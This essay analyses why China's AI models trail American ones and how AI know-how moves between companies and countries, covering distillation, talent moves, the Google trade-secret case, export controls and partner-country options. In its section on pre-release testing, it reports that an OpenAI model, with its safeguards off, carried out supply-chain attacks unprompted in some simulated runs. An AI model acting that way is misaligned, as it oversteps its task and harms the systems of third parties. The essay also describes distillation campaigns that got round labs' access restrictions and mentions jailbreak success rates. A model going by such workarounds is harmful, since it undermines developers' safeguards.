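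*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that secrecy could considerably slow this kind of catching up, but that developers with small budgets will still close the gap eventually as long as some progress is shared. That may be too late for a country that fears losing a race to AGI.

### Why China has more researchers and weaker models

More authors at the leading AI conference now work in China than in the United States, yet China's best models still trail. The simplest explanation is a shortage of chips. A country with many researchers and few chips should do well at conferences but less well at building the largest models. A shortage would also produce a lag of about the right size, and it fits how Chinese companies have behaved. According to DW (2026), they responded to American restrictions on advanced chips by releasing dozens of open models built on technology that was good enough.

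The effect of money is hard to separate from the effect of chips, because frontier labs spend most of their money on computing. Export controls separate the two a little by stopping Chinese companies from buying as many of the best chips as they can afford. If Chinese investment rose sharply while China's chip supply and its lag stayed the same, that would suggest chips matter more than money.

Lack of experience at the frontier could also hold China back, since more of the people who have worked on very large training runs are probably in America. Some problems appear only in much larger runs, so the efficiency of Chinese models at moderate scale doesn't rule this out. But xAI's history suggests that a newcomer with enough chips can acquire the experience quickly. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, and by March 2026 its best model was second on Arena, 8 points behind the leader. xAI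 hired researchers from established American laboratories, though, which would be harder for a company in China.

Meta has far more chips and money than Mistral or DeepSeek, but in March 2026 its best Arena rating was 1,335, about 80 points below Mistral's. Stanford HAI attributes this to a slowdown in Meta's releases since early 2025. Something other than chips and money must explain why one of the richest American companies fell behind a French start-up, most likely the decisions, skills and organisation that make up know-how. That know-how varies a great deal between companies in the same country, so it is hard to treat as a national advantage.

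American companies may also keep their best models private for a while. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025, so a lag measured from the release date would be almost four months too short. Tuning models to benchmarks can also hide a gap, which may be why the tests DeepSeek chose showed a lag of two months and CAISI's showed eight. Both practices suggest that China trails by more than some published scores imply, unless Chinese companies hold back their best models for just as long, but they don't explain why it trails.

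With better records from the laboratories, researchers could distinguish between most of these explanations. Figures for the total compute used on each model, including experiments and reinforcement learning, would show whether Chinese models really are more efficient. Records of when companies finished their models would show how much secrecy distorts the measured lag. Giving every model private tests on the day of its release would limit the effect of tuning.

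A sudden change in the supply of chips would be even more informative. If a Chinese laboratory gained access to five times as much compute and its lag soon disappeared, a shortage of chips would have been the main cause. If it was still several months behind after two or three more training runs, less experience or weaker methods would be the more likely cause.

Small differences in know-how will be hard to detect even with good records. A twofold national advantage in efficiency is worth only about three months at the growth rates in the worked example, while models from a single company can differ 41-fold in efficiency. If models keep varying that much, researchers would need roughly 70 comparable models from each country to have a good chance of detecting a twofold difference. In 2025, the United States produced 50 notable models of all kinds and China produced 30.

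## How AI know-how leaves a company or a country

A national lead in know-how lasts only until rivals acquire the same know-how. They can read a laboratory's papers, download its open-weight models, hire its staff, train on its models' outputs or steal its files. Some of these channels give rivals a capability, such as a model that solves difficult mathematics problems. Others reveal how a developer produced that capability, which rivals must know to build the next model themselves.

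| Channel | Capability the follower gets | What it learns about the process | Dated case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | None until it trains its own model | The method, but seldom the data or the failures | Google's Transformer, 2017 |
| Open-weight models | Everything the model can do, given chips to run it | The model's design, but not how to train it | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 |
| People who change jobs | None at first | Judgement, failed experiments and working habits | Wu Yonghui to ByteDance, 2025 |
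| Distillation | Part of the stronger model's ability | Little, unless the outputs reveal its reasoning | Anthropic's accusations, February 2026 |
| Stolen or leaked weights | Everything the model can do, given chips to run it | The model's design, but not how to train it | Meta's first Llama model, March 2023 |
| Stolen documents or code | None at first | Whatever the owner wrote down | Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–23 |

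### Papers and open weights

For years the leading companies published their most important methods. OpenAI broke with this in March 2023, when its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, data, hardware and training method.

Researchers who left universities for companies were already publishing less. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) studies this shift between 2005 and 2020, using data on 150,000 computer scientists. It compares authors whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference with similar authors whose papers were rejected. Having a paper accepted raised an author's chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. Those who moved then published less, which reduced the number of public papers by about 1,000 a year in AI and 2,000 a year in other areas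 of computer science. For comparison, the NeurIPS conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019.

That loss hurts American universities as well as foreign rivals. It probably also makes job moves a more important way for know-how to spread, because outsiders can't learn unpublished methods from papers.

Releasing a model's weights passes on more capability than publishing a paper does, and it also reveals the model's design. In November 2023 the Chinese start-up 01.AI acknowledged that its Yi model used the design of Meta's Llama, although it had trained the model itself. By Mertens and colleagues' figures, 01.AI got more out of its compute than OpenAI did, so some of what looks like Chinese efficiency began with an American design. But a company that downloads the weights does not get the training data, the training code or the record of failed attempts, and 01.AI had to produce its own.

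### From o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning models show how little information a strong follower may need to catch up. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason before answering, and that its scores rose with more of this training and with more time to think. The announcement included a few complete examples of the model's reasoning, but users saw only a summary of it. OpenAI did not disclose the learning algorithm, the training problems or how it scored answers.

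Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what it was. DeepSeek already had an important part of it. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, its DeepSeekMath paper had described a learning method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. If a correct answer earns one point and four of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so training favours those four and discourages the other 12. GRPO does not need the second large model that the usual method used to estimate how well each answer was likely to do.

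DeepSeek then applied GRPO to V3, a general model it released in December 2024. Its paper on R1 describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that was rewarded only for correct final answers and for setting out its reasoning in the right format. R1-Zero had no worked examples to imitate, but its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. For R1 itself, which came out on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek added thousands of worked examples and further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on the same test, against 79.2% for OpenAI's December version of o1.

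DeepSeek also had to find out what didn't work. In 2023, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* found that feedback on every step trained a better judge of solutions than feedback on final answers alone. DeepSeek tried rewarding individual steps and searching through many possible steps, but could not get either to work well enough at scale. A less experienced team following the published literature could have wasted months on these methods.

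R1 came out a little over four months after OpenAI announced o1-preview, but OpenAI had discovered the method earlier. Press reports in November 2023 had described a secret reasoning project at the company, so secrecy may have protected the method for most of a year until a product revealed it. Moonshot released Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model also trained with reinforcement learning, on the same day as R1. Since two Chinese companies arrived at the same time, OpenAI's announcement most likely pointed strong teams to something already within their reach.

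OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published that September, DeepSeek said it had not done so deliberately, although the web data used to train V3 contained text that OpenAI's models had written. Such text may have made V3 a better starting point for R1, but DeepSeek could not have learned from it how to run the reinforcement learning.

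### Three researchers who went to Chinese companies

People who change jobs can take with them knowledge that was never written down, and the law does little to prevent this. Trade-secret law forbids them to take documents or disclose specific secrets but allows them to use their general skills. California also does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

Sheehan and Zhuang recount that Yang Zhilin graduated from Tsinghua University in 2015, was lead author of widely cited papers with some of the field's most influential researchers, and then founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has since raised more than a billion dollars. His best-known papers, Transformer-XL and XLNet, date from 2019, and anyone can read them. He presumably also learned how to choose good problems. But both papers are older than the huge training runs now used to build frontier models,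 so Moonshot's staff probably learned to manage such runs by doing them.

Wu Yonghui's knowledge was more recent. He had helped develop Google's Gemini models, according to Mint, and joined ByteDance in early 2025. About a year later, ByteDance had the top-rated Chinese model on Arena. How much he contributed to that is unclear, because ByteDance already had plenty of chips and engineers, and nobody has shown which of its methods came from him.

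Yao Shunyu was already known for ReAct, a published method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and using tools, when he joined OpenAI in 2024. Tencent named him its chief AI scientist in December 2025. He presumably knows a good deal about how OpenAI trains models to carry out long tasks, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that knowledge he may legally use or how much would work with Tencent's models and chips.

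Detailed knowledge of this kind also goes out of date. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a year-old recipe needs three times as much compute as the latest one to get the same result. Good judgement about which experiments to run should stay valuable for longer.

The best data on job moves track moves between companies in the same market. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to map the moves of AI workers in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The 10% of firms that attracted the most AI workers took 73% of them in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. But the leading firms kept changing. In an average year, more than a quarter of the most central American firms left that group, compared with fewer than a tenth in the network of other workers.

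A company's lead in talent is therefore hard to keep, even at home. A country can keep the know-how that one of its companies loses to another, since a method that moves from OpenAI to Anthropic is still in the United States. But Li and colleagues left out moves between the three markets and did not cover China. They also defined AI work so broadly that Walmart and General Motors rank among the ten most central American firms, so the results may not hold for the few people who train frontier models.

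### Training on a rival's outputs

A developer that distils a rival's model needs only the model's answers to many questions, not its code or weights, as Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* explains.

In its R1 paper, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Reinforcement learning like that used for R1-Zero brought the model to 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, while training on R1's outputs, known as distillation, brought it to 72.6%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is an economical way to improve a small model, but that advancing the frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A follower can gain more capability by copying a stronger model than by doing its own reinforcement learning, but learn less about how to produce that capability.

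American laboratories routinely distil their own models but object to rivals distilling them without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the technique itself legitimate. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. In June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest such campaign it had seen.

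The American government joined in on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of model distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. By then, Anthropic had raised its own count to seven laboratories. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, found related activity across more than 15,000 users, and traced a core group to people linked to Moonshot.

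China's commerce ministry called the American government's claims groundless. A spokesperson said that developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Both articles appeared in the Global Times, a state newspaper. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment.

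The evidence is mainly the companies' own counts. Nobody has published server logs or training data that would let an outsider check them, and similar answers from two models do not prove that one learned from the other, as IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out. The advisory gives the companies' claims some support. But the White House has promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, so the government's claims may not be independent of the companies'.

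Even if every accusation is true, the figures do not show how much the Chinese models gained. If Anthropic's 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. That is far too little to replace pretraining. But fine-tuning takes only millions of examples, so the exchanges could supply a large part of a model's later training, even when divided among three companies.

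A better test of how much distillation matters may be under way. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. The Information then reported, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models, a claim IBTimes UK describes as unverified. If it is true, distillers mainly respond to one company's defences by moving to another. If all the American laboratories tightened their defences and the Chinese lag then grew, distillation would look like an important reason the lag has been so short. Some data would still get through, because developers can buy records of legitimate customers' conversations with a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

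### The theft of Google's files

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files covered Google's own AI chips, its network cards, and the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

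During this period Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document from his company about Google's 10,000-chip system: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August but left the theft convictions in place. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In his ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Atkins, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, 2026), but at the sentencing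 on 1 September he called it systematic and brazen. He sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, as Hess reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

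The case proves that an insider took valuable documents, but not that a Chinese company gained anything from them. Ding's lawyers argued that nobody had shown any commercial use of the material, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The files described machinery that is hard to reproduce without Google's chips and the engineers who run them. Ding's start-up would still have had much to work out, like the laser builders who had only written instructions.

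Stolen weights would be useful much sooner. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online. The public record probably understates theft of every kind, because the most successful thefts go undetected.

### What American developers take from China

Know-how also moves from China to the United States, mostly through open publication. DeepSeek published R1's weights and described its training, and American researchers were using its methods within weeks. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, switched to one of these methods, GRPO, for an update of its Tülu 3 model in February 2025.

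Many American start-ups build their products on Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, they often say that these models offer a mix of performance and low cost that they can't get from closed American models. The South China Morning Post reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, generated early training data for its Inkling model with other models, including Kimi K2.5. Unlike the alleged campaigns against Claude, using Kimi did not require fraudulent accounts, because Moonshot offers the model's weights for download.

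The Chinese models probably help American start-ups and universities more than they help OpenAI or Anthropic, whose own models are stronger. But the leading laboratories can read the Chinese papers too, and they publish much less in return.

### Whether to lock down the laboratories

Aschenbrenner wants to prevent leaks by treating algorithmic secrets like military ones, with strict vetting, researchers working in secure rooms, and help from government security experts. He argues that secrecy could turn a lead of months into one of years.

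The formula for the lag supports Aschenbrenner if the leader's methods stay secret. If those methods are ten times as efficient as the follower's, the low end of his estimate, a follower with one-fifth of the leader's compute would lag by ln(5 × 10) / ln 15 years, or about 17 months. The lag would be about seven months if their methods were equally efficient, and about 28 months if the leader's were 100 times as efficient.

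However, at a threefold gain each year, a tenfold advantage takes about two years to build up and a hundredfold advantage about four, assuming the follower discovers nothing for itself. If the follower made half as much progress as the leader on a logarithmic scale, the tenfold advantage would shrink to about threefold, and the lag to 12 months. Chinese laboratories seem unlikely to stop making discoveries, since DeepSeek had GRPO before OpenAI announced o1-preview.

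In June 2024, Aschenbrenner expected key breakthroughs to leak to China within two years. That period has ended. Ding had taken his files before it began, and no court has since found that anyone stole a frontier training method for China. Reasoning models did reach China well within the two years, but the public evidence suggests that this came from OpenAI's announcement of o1 and DeepSeek's own work. OpenAI would have had to keep o1 itself secret to prevent this, because vetting staff and using secure rooms would not have stopped either one.

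Selling a model also exposes it to distillation, even if its developer's offices are secure. A laboratory could offer its best models only to a few trusted customers, but it would then lose some of the revenue that pays for its chips.

Secrecy can also slow the leader. Los Alamos let its scientists discuss problems across divisions because the work went faster that way, but one of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs, was spying for the Soviet Union. If security rules slowed American progress on algorithms by a fifth, then after two years American laboratories would need about 1.5 times as much compute for the same result as they would without the rules. That would be worthwhile if secrecy secured a tenfold advantage, but not if it only delayed a self-reliant follower by an extra four months, which is worth about 1.4-fold.

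The effect of strict vetting on foreign staff could be worse. About two-thirds of the authors at American institutions in Carnegie's 2025 sample took their first degree abroad. Many of them may now be citizens, but strict vetting would still exclude or discourage some of the people American laboratories depend on. China can stop some of its researchers from leaving the country, but researchers pushed out of an American laboratory take their tacit knowledge to whoever hires them next.

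Vetting might not have caught Ding either. He had lived in the United States since 2010 and had worked at Google for three years before he began copying files. His lawyers argued that many employees and contractors could open much of the same material, which is also a reason to tighten access. Google could have restricted those files, or flagged the copying of hundreds of them, without screening employees by country of birth.

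Under a narrower policy, a company would keep model weights on a few guarded servers, share the details of each major breakthrough only with the dozens of people who need them, and watch for bulk copying. This would do little to slow work or hurt recruitment, and it would make a theft like Ding's much harder, though it probably would not have delayed R1.

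## What partner countries gain from cooperation

The fifth step of the argument is that the leader's partners will share in its gains. How much they share depends on what they receive, which could be use of the leader's models, data centres on their own soil, places for their scientists in joint research, or part ownership or control of a laboratory.

By using a model, a country's companies and civil servants learn how to apply AI, which is very valuable if Ding is right that wide use matters most. But they learn very little about training the next model, and the developer can end their access by closing an account. Hosting a data centre brings more lasting benefits. Local engineers may learn to keep thousands of chips working together, if the owner hires them, and the chips stay in the country if relations worsen. But the chips become outdated within a few years, and replacements come from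 the same supplier.

A partner country that buys shares in an AI laboratory gets part of the profits and, if its stake is large enough, a say in how it is run. Owning shares does not teach the country how to rescue a failing training run, though a government that controlled the laboratory could require it to train local staff. Joint research passes on the most know-how, because the partner's scientists learn by doing the work and keep that knowledge after the project ends.

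### Britain and the American bomb

Britain lost its access to American nuclear research in 1946, so its case shows what a partner keeps after cooperation ends. Early in the war, Britain was ahead of the United States in this research. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a uranium bomb could be small enough for an aircraft to carry. In July 1941 a British government committee code-named MAUD concluded that such a bomb was feasible, and its report helped persuade Washington to start a full programme. Roosevelt proposed that autumn to combine the two countries' efforts, but British officials thought they were ahead and were slow to respond. By the end of 1942 the American project was far larger, and its managers had begun to limit what they told the British.

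Churchill and Roosevelt restored the exchange of atomic information between Britain and the United States in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Each government promised never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against third parties or give them information without the other's consent. Britain let the American president decide what commercial benefit Britain would get after the war. Scientists from the two countries who worked on the same problem could share everything, but sharing information about how to build and run large plants required separate arrangements.

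About two dozen scientists from the British mission then worked at Los Alamos. James Tuck helped develop the explosive lenses for the plutonium bomb, Peierls led a theoretical group, and William Penney studied the effects of the blast. Other British scientists worked on separating uranium in the United States or on reactors in Montreal. Hardly any of them got to know the plutonium plant at Hanford. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, later called the British contribution helpful but not vital, while Hans Bethe considered it essential to the work of the theoretical division, which he headed.

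In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war until both sides ended it. Roosevelt died seven months later, and American officials could not find their copy of the agreement, which had ended up in his naval aide's files. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred sharing weapons information with any other country. Most of those who voted for it had never heard of the Quebec Agreement.

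British ministers decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb alone. Penney led the work, with help from Klaus Fuchs until Fuchs was arrested in 1950, and the team tested a plutonium bomb off north-western Australia on 3 October 1952. The bomb used the basic design that the team's senior members had worked on at Los Alamos. To make the plutonium, British engineers built air-cooled reactors, unlike the water-cooled ones at Hanford. Britain kept the skills its own people had practised but had to work out much of the rest.

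The Soviet Union had stolen documents but no team at Los Alamos, yet it tested a bomb three years before Britain, which did have a team there. This is weak evidence that documents are worth more than people, because Stalin gave his project top priority in 1945, while Britain decided late to build a bomb and was short of money.

Britain also lost access to what the Americans learned after 1946. It had to develop its own hydrogen bomb, and its first fully successful test came in November 1957, five years after the American one. By then the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, and Washington wanted help from allied scientists. Congress changed the law, and the two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement in July 1958. The amended law allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with allies that had already made substantial progress by themselves. Britain qualified because of its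 independent work, even though that work had duplicated American research.

Renewed access also made Britain dependent on American decisions. It began making a version of an American warhead and planned to arm its bombers with an American missile, Skybolt. Washington cancelled Skybolt in 1962 for its own reasons, and Britain had to negotiate for Polaris submarine missiles instead.

### Chips in the Gulf

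The Gulf states' agreements with the United States are mainly about chips and buildings. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* (2025) authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. The approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement does not list, and the department monitors compliance continuously. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) argues that the country with the most computing power will lead, so the United States needs data centres abroad to outscale China.

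In July 2026 the UAE got much better terms for importing advanced AI chips. Under the rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), its government agencies, G42 and G42's cloud company Core42 can import them without a licence. But the two companies must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again. According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, their approval lapses automatically on that date unless the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives notice otherwise.

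Nobody seems to know what G42 would have to do to become an American company. *Will G42 become a US company?* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) reports that specialists in export controls had never seen a clause requiring this. It might mean registering in an American state or selling a majority of the shares. G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments that want their data beyond the reach of foreign courts, but American warrants can compel an American company to hand over data it holds anywhere in the world. If G42 complied fully, it would keep its chips but lose much of what it can offer those governments.

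The UAE has some bargaining power because it has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, Microsoft owns part of G42, and the Emirati fund MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. But these ties give it little control. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) reports that no Gulf investor owns 5% of Anthropic, the stake at which the company would have to name the investor in its filing for a share sale.

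A partner country's gains also depend on who owns the data centres. In November 2026 Washington approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, but up to 200,000 will go to data centres owned by American companies, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Qatar's state AI company will get the rest. The American-owned sites will bring Qatar jobs and perhaps faster services, but Qatar could not decide to train a national model on them. Such sites can also be targets. Strikes in March 2026 damaged two Amazon facilities in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of its zones there.

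In November 2026 BIS also extended its controls to chips already abroad, with the stated aim of stopping companies from getting round export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). A foreign data centre now needs Washington's permission to give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power, even if it bought its chips legally and took on the customer later. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold in the rule's own units, equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Owning the chips therefore gives a host less freedom than it might expect, at least if it wants to buy more.

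President Trump threatened in the same month to tax American companies that build data centres overseas. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) quotes people who think the uncertainty could help Gulf companies replace American ones. It might help Gulf companies that sell cooling systems, but nobody in the Gulf makes a substitute for Nvidia's chips.

### Pax Silica and the exports programme

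Pax Silica is an American-led grouping focused on supply chains. Its members coordinate on minerals, energy, chips, factories and AI infrastructure, and encourage investment in one another's industries. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) by ITIF, an American technology think tank. The European Union joined in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). ITIF does not describe any right to frontier models or training methods.

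Membership does not guarantee chips either. Singapore was one of the seven founders, yet the November rule required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that the chips would end up in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for buyers with American headquarters, so an American company can equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean company can.

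A partner that supplies something the leader cannot replace has a stronger position than one that only buys, because it too has something to withhold. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need.

The American AI Exports Program is openly a sales effort. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) asked groups of companies to offer complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The call presumes that at least 51% of the hardware by value will be American. Americans must normally own and control at least 51% of the company that owns the model, although a foreign open-weight model can qualify if an American-owned company adapts and supports it. In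 exceptional cases, a foreign "national champion" can supply the main hardware or the model, but only in a package for its own country. Training for local workers is optional.

The US government selected 33 groups in November from 78 company applications to its AI exports programme, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. Selected groups get official help with marketing, but no guarantee of a contract, a loan or an export licence. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the government should use the programme as economic statecraft and not just approve deals that companies would have made anyway. This would probably bring more countries into the American AI system, but they would learn to build their own only if buyers demanded that in their contracts.

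### Early access to unreleased models

Britain's AI Security Institute tests some American models before their public release, under voluntary agreements with the laboratories. In September 2026 the institute reported that it had tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model carried out a supply-chain attack without being asked to in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model.

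British officials therefore learn what a model can do, and perhaps how to defend against it, before most governments do. They also build a staff that can test frontier systems. But they do not learn how OpenAI trained the model. No law requires the companies to take part, so a company could end access, or the US government could press it to do so.

Paying customers get less than partners do. When OpenAI released Astra, the public version refused advanced requests about hacking, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. There are good safety reasons for these limits, since the skills that find a flaw in a power company's software can also be used to exploit it. But they leave a private company to decide which foreign defenders to trust, and a country with an ordinary subscription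 may lack the capability it most needs. If models become more dangerous as they improve, laboratories will have reason to restrict access to more of the models' capabilities.

| Arrangement | What the partner gets | Who can withdraw it | What the partner would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| British mission to Los Alamos | Joint research on the bomb | The United States, which did so in 1946 | Scientists who had done the work |
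| Gulf chip approvals | Chips and data centres | The US Commerce Department | Installed chips and some operating skill |
| Pax Silica | Coordination and investment | Any member, for its own contribution | Mines and factories already built |
| American AI Exports Program | Products to buy, with official backing | The sellers and the US government | Equipment, and any training in the contract |
| UK AI Security Institute's testing | Early access to some models | The laboratories | People who can test and defend systems |

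### Building a national model

A country that fears a cut-off can train its own models. France's Mistral AI is the leading European example, though its know-how came partly from American companies. Arthur Mensch had worked for Google DeepMind in Paris, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had worked for Meta there, before the three founded Mistral in 2023. A foreign laboratory that employs local researchers on its main projects can evidently teach them enough to compete with it, much as Los Alamos did for Penney. In 2025 ASML, a European company with a strong position in the chip industry, became Mistral's largest shareholder.

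In August 2025, South Korea's science ministry picked five teams to compete in developing national models with public support. Their goal was to reach 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, and the ministry planned to eliminate teams in stages. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud, part of one of the country's strongest internet companies. The ministry had asked for independent models, but Naver had found it easier to use a component from Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, than to build its own.

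The best argument for such projects is that they keep a skilled team together. Researchers who have trained large models can apply a published method within months, as DeepSeek's did, and can judge whether a foreign supplier's claims are true. Their country may also have something to trade, as Britain did when it signed its 1958 nuclear agreement with the United States. A year-old model is good enough for many hospitals and ministries.

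The first argument against building a national model is that it is likely to lag behind the leader. Mistral was almost a year behind on Arena's ratings in March 2026, which is what the growth formula predicts for a developer with about a twelfth of the leader's compute. If AI research accelerates, a one-year lag could mean a very large gap in capability. A national model also provides only partial independence, because both countries train on American chips. It makes more sense as insurance against a cut-off than as a way to win the race.

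### Adopting Chinese models

Open-weight models from China cost far less than leading American models. A ministry can download one and run it on its own machines, and nobody in China can switch it off. Kyle Chan told Congress that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and that teams from Japan to Africa were building on them. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen heavily in its customer service.

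Retraining an open model on local data may be the only practical choice for poorer countries that want a strong model under their own control. Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that countries outside the rich world have to adopt systems designed for other people's languages and conditions. They cite figures showing that only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access, so a national frontier laboratory is unlikely there. Local engineers can still do the retraining, and they learn from it.

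But a Chinese company can stop releasing open models whenever openness no longer suits it or Beijing, leaving users with an old model whose advantage would fade. Chan also points to tests by CAISI and others in which attempts to bypass safety rules succeeded more often on Chinese models than on American ones. Users also need chips to run the models, and China's factories cannot yet make enough advanced chips for its own developers. A country that chooses Chinese models will therefore often run them on American hardware, under American rules. It could also be left out of the American exports programme, which excludes open models from Chinese companies.

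### A joint laboratory

Middle powers could instead pool their money and people. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European countries founded in 1954. Its members pay roughly in proportion to their national income and share the results. In a "CERN for AI", researchers from member countries would gain know-how by working together, as British scientists did with the Americans at Los Alamos, but no senior partner could send them home.

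The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated that a joint European laboratory would cost about €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. That is perhaps $13 billion a year, roughly a twelfth of what the four biggest American spenders each plan to spend, on average, in 2026. A laboratory of that size would trail them by about 11 months if its methods were equally good and its compute were proportional to its spending. If its methods were half as efficient, which is likely for a new organisation, it would trail by 14 months. The gap may be smaller, because American companies use many of their chips to serve customers, while the joint laboratory could use nearly all of its chips for research. However, a flat budget would leave it further behind every year.

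At that price, middle powers would probably get a company like Mistral with a larger staff. If they spent more, they would have many of the researchers they need to reach the frontier. Europe, Britain, South Korea and Singapore together employed about half as many of the researchers in Carnegie's count as the United States did. They could also find the money, since $160 billion is about half of one per cent of the combined yearly output of the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada. The hardest problem is chips. The members would have to buy most of them from Nvidia, and the US government could refuse to license the sales. The members could then threaten to withhold ASML's machines, but withholding them would also damage the factories that make the members' own chips.

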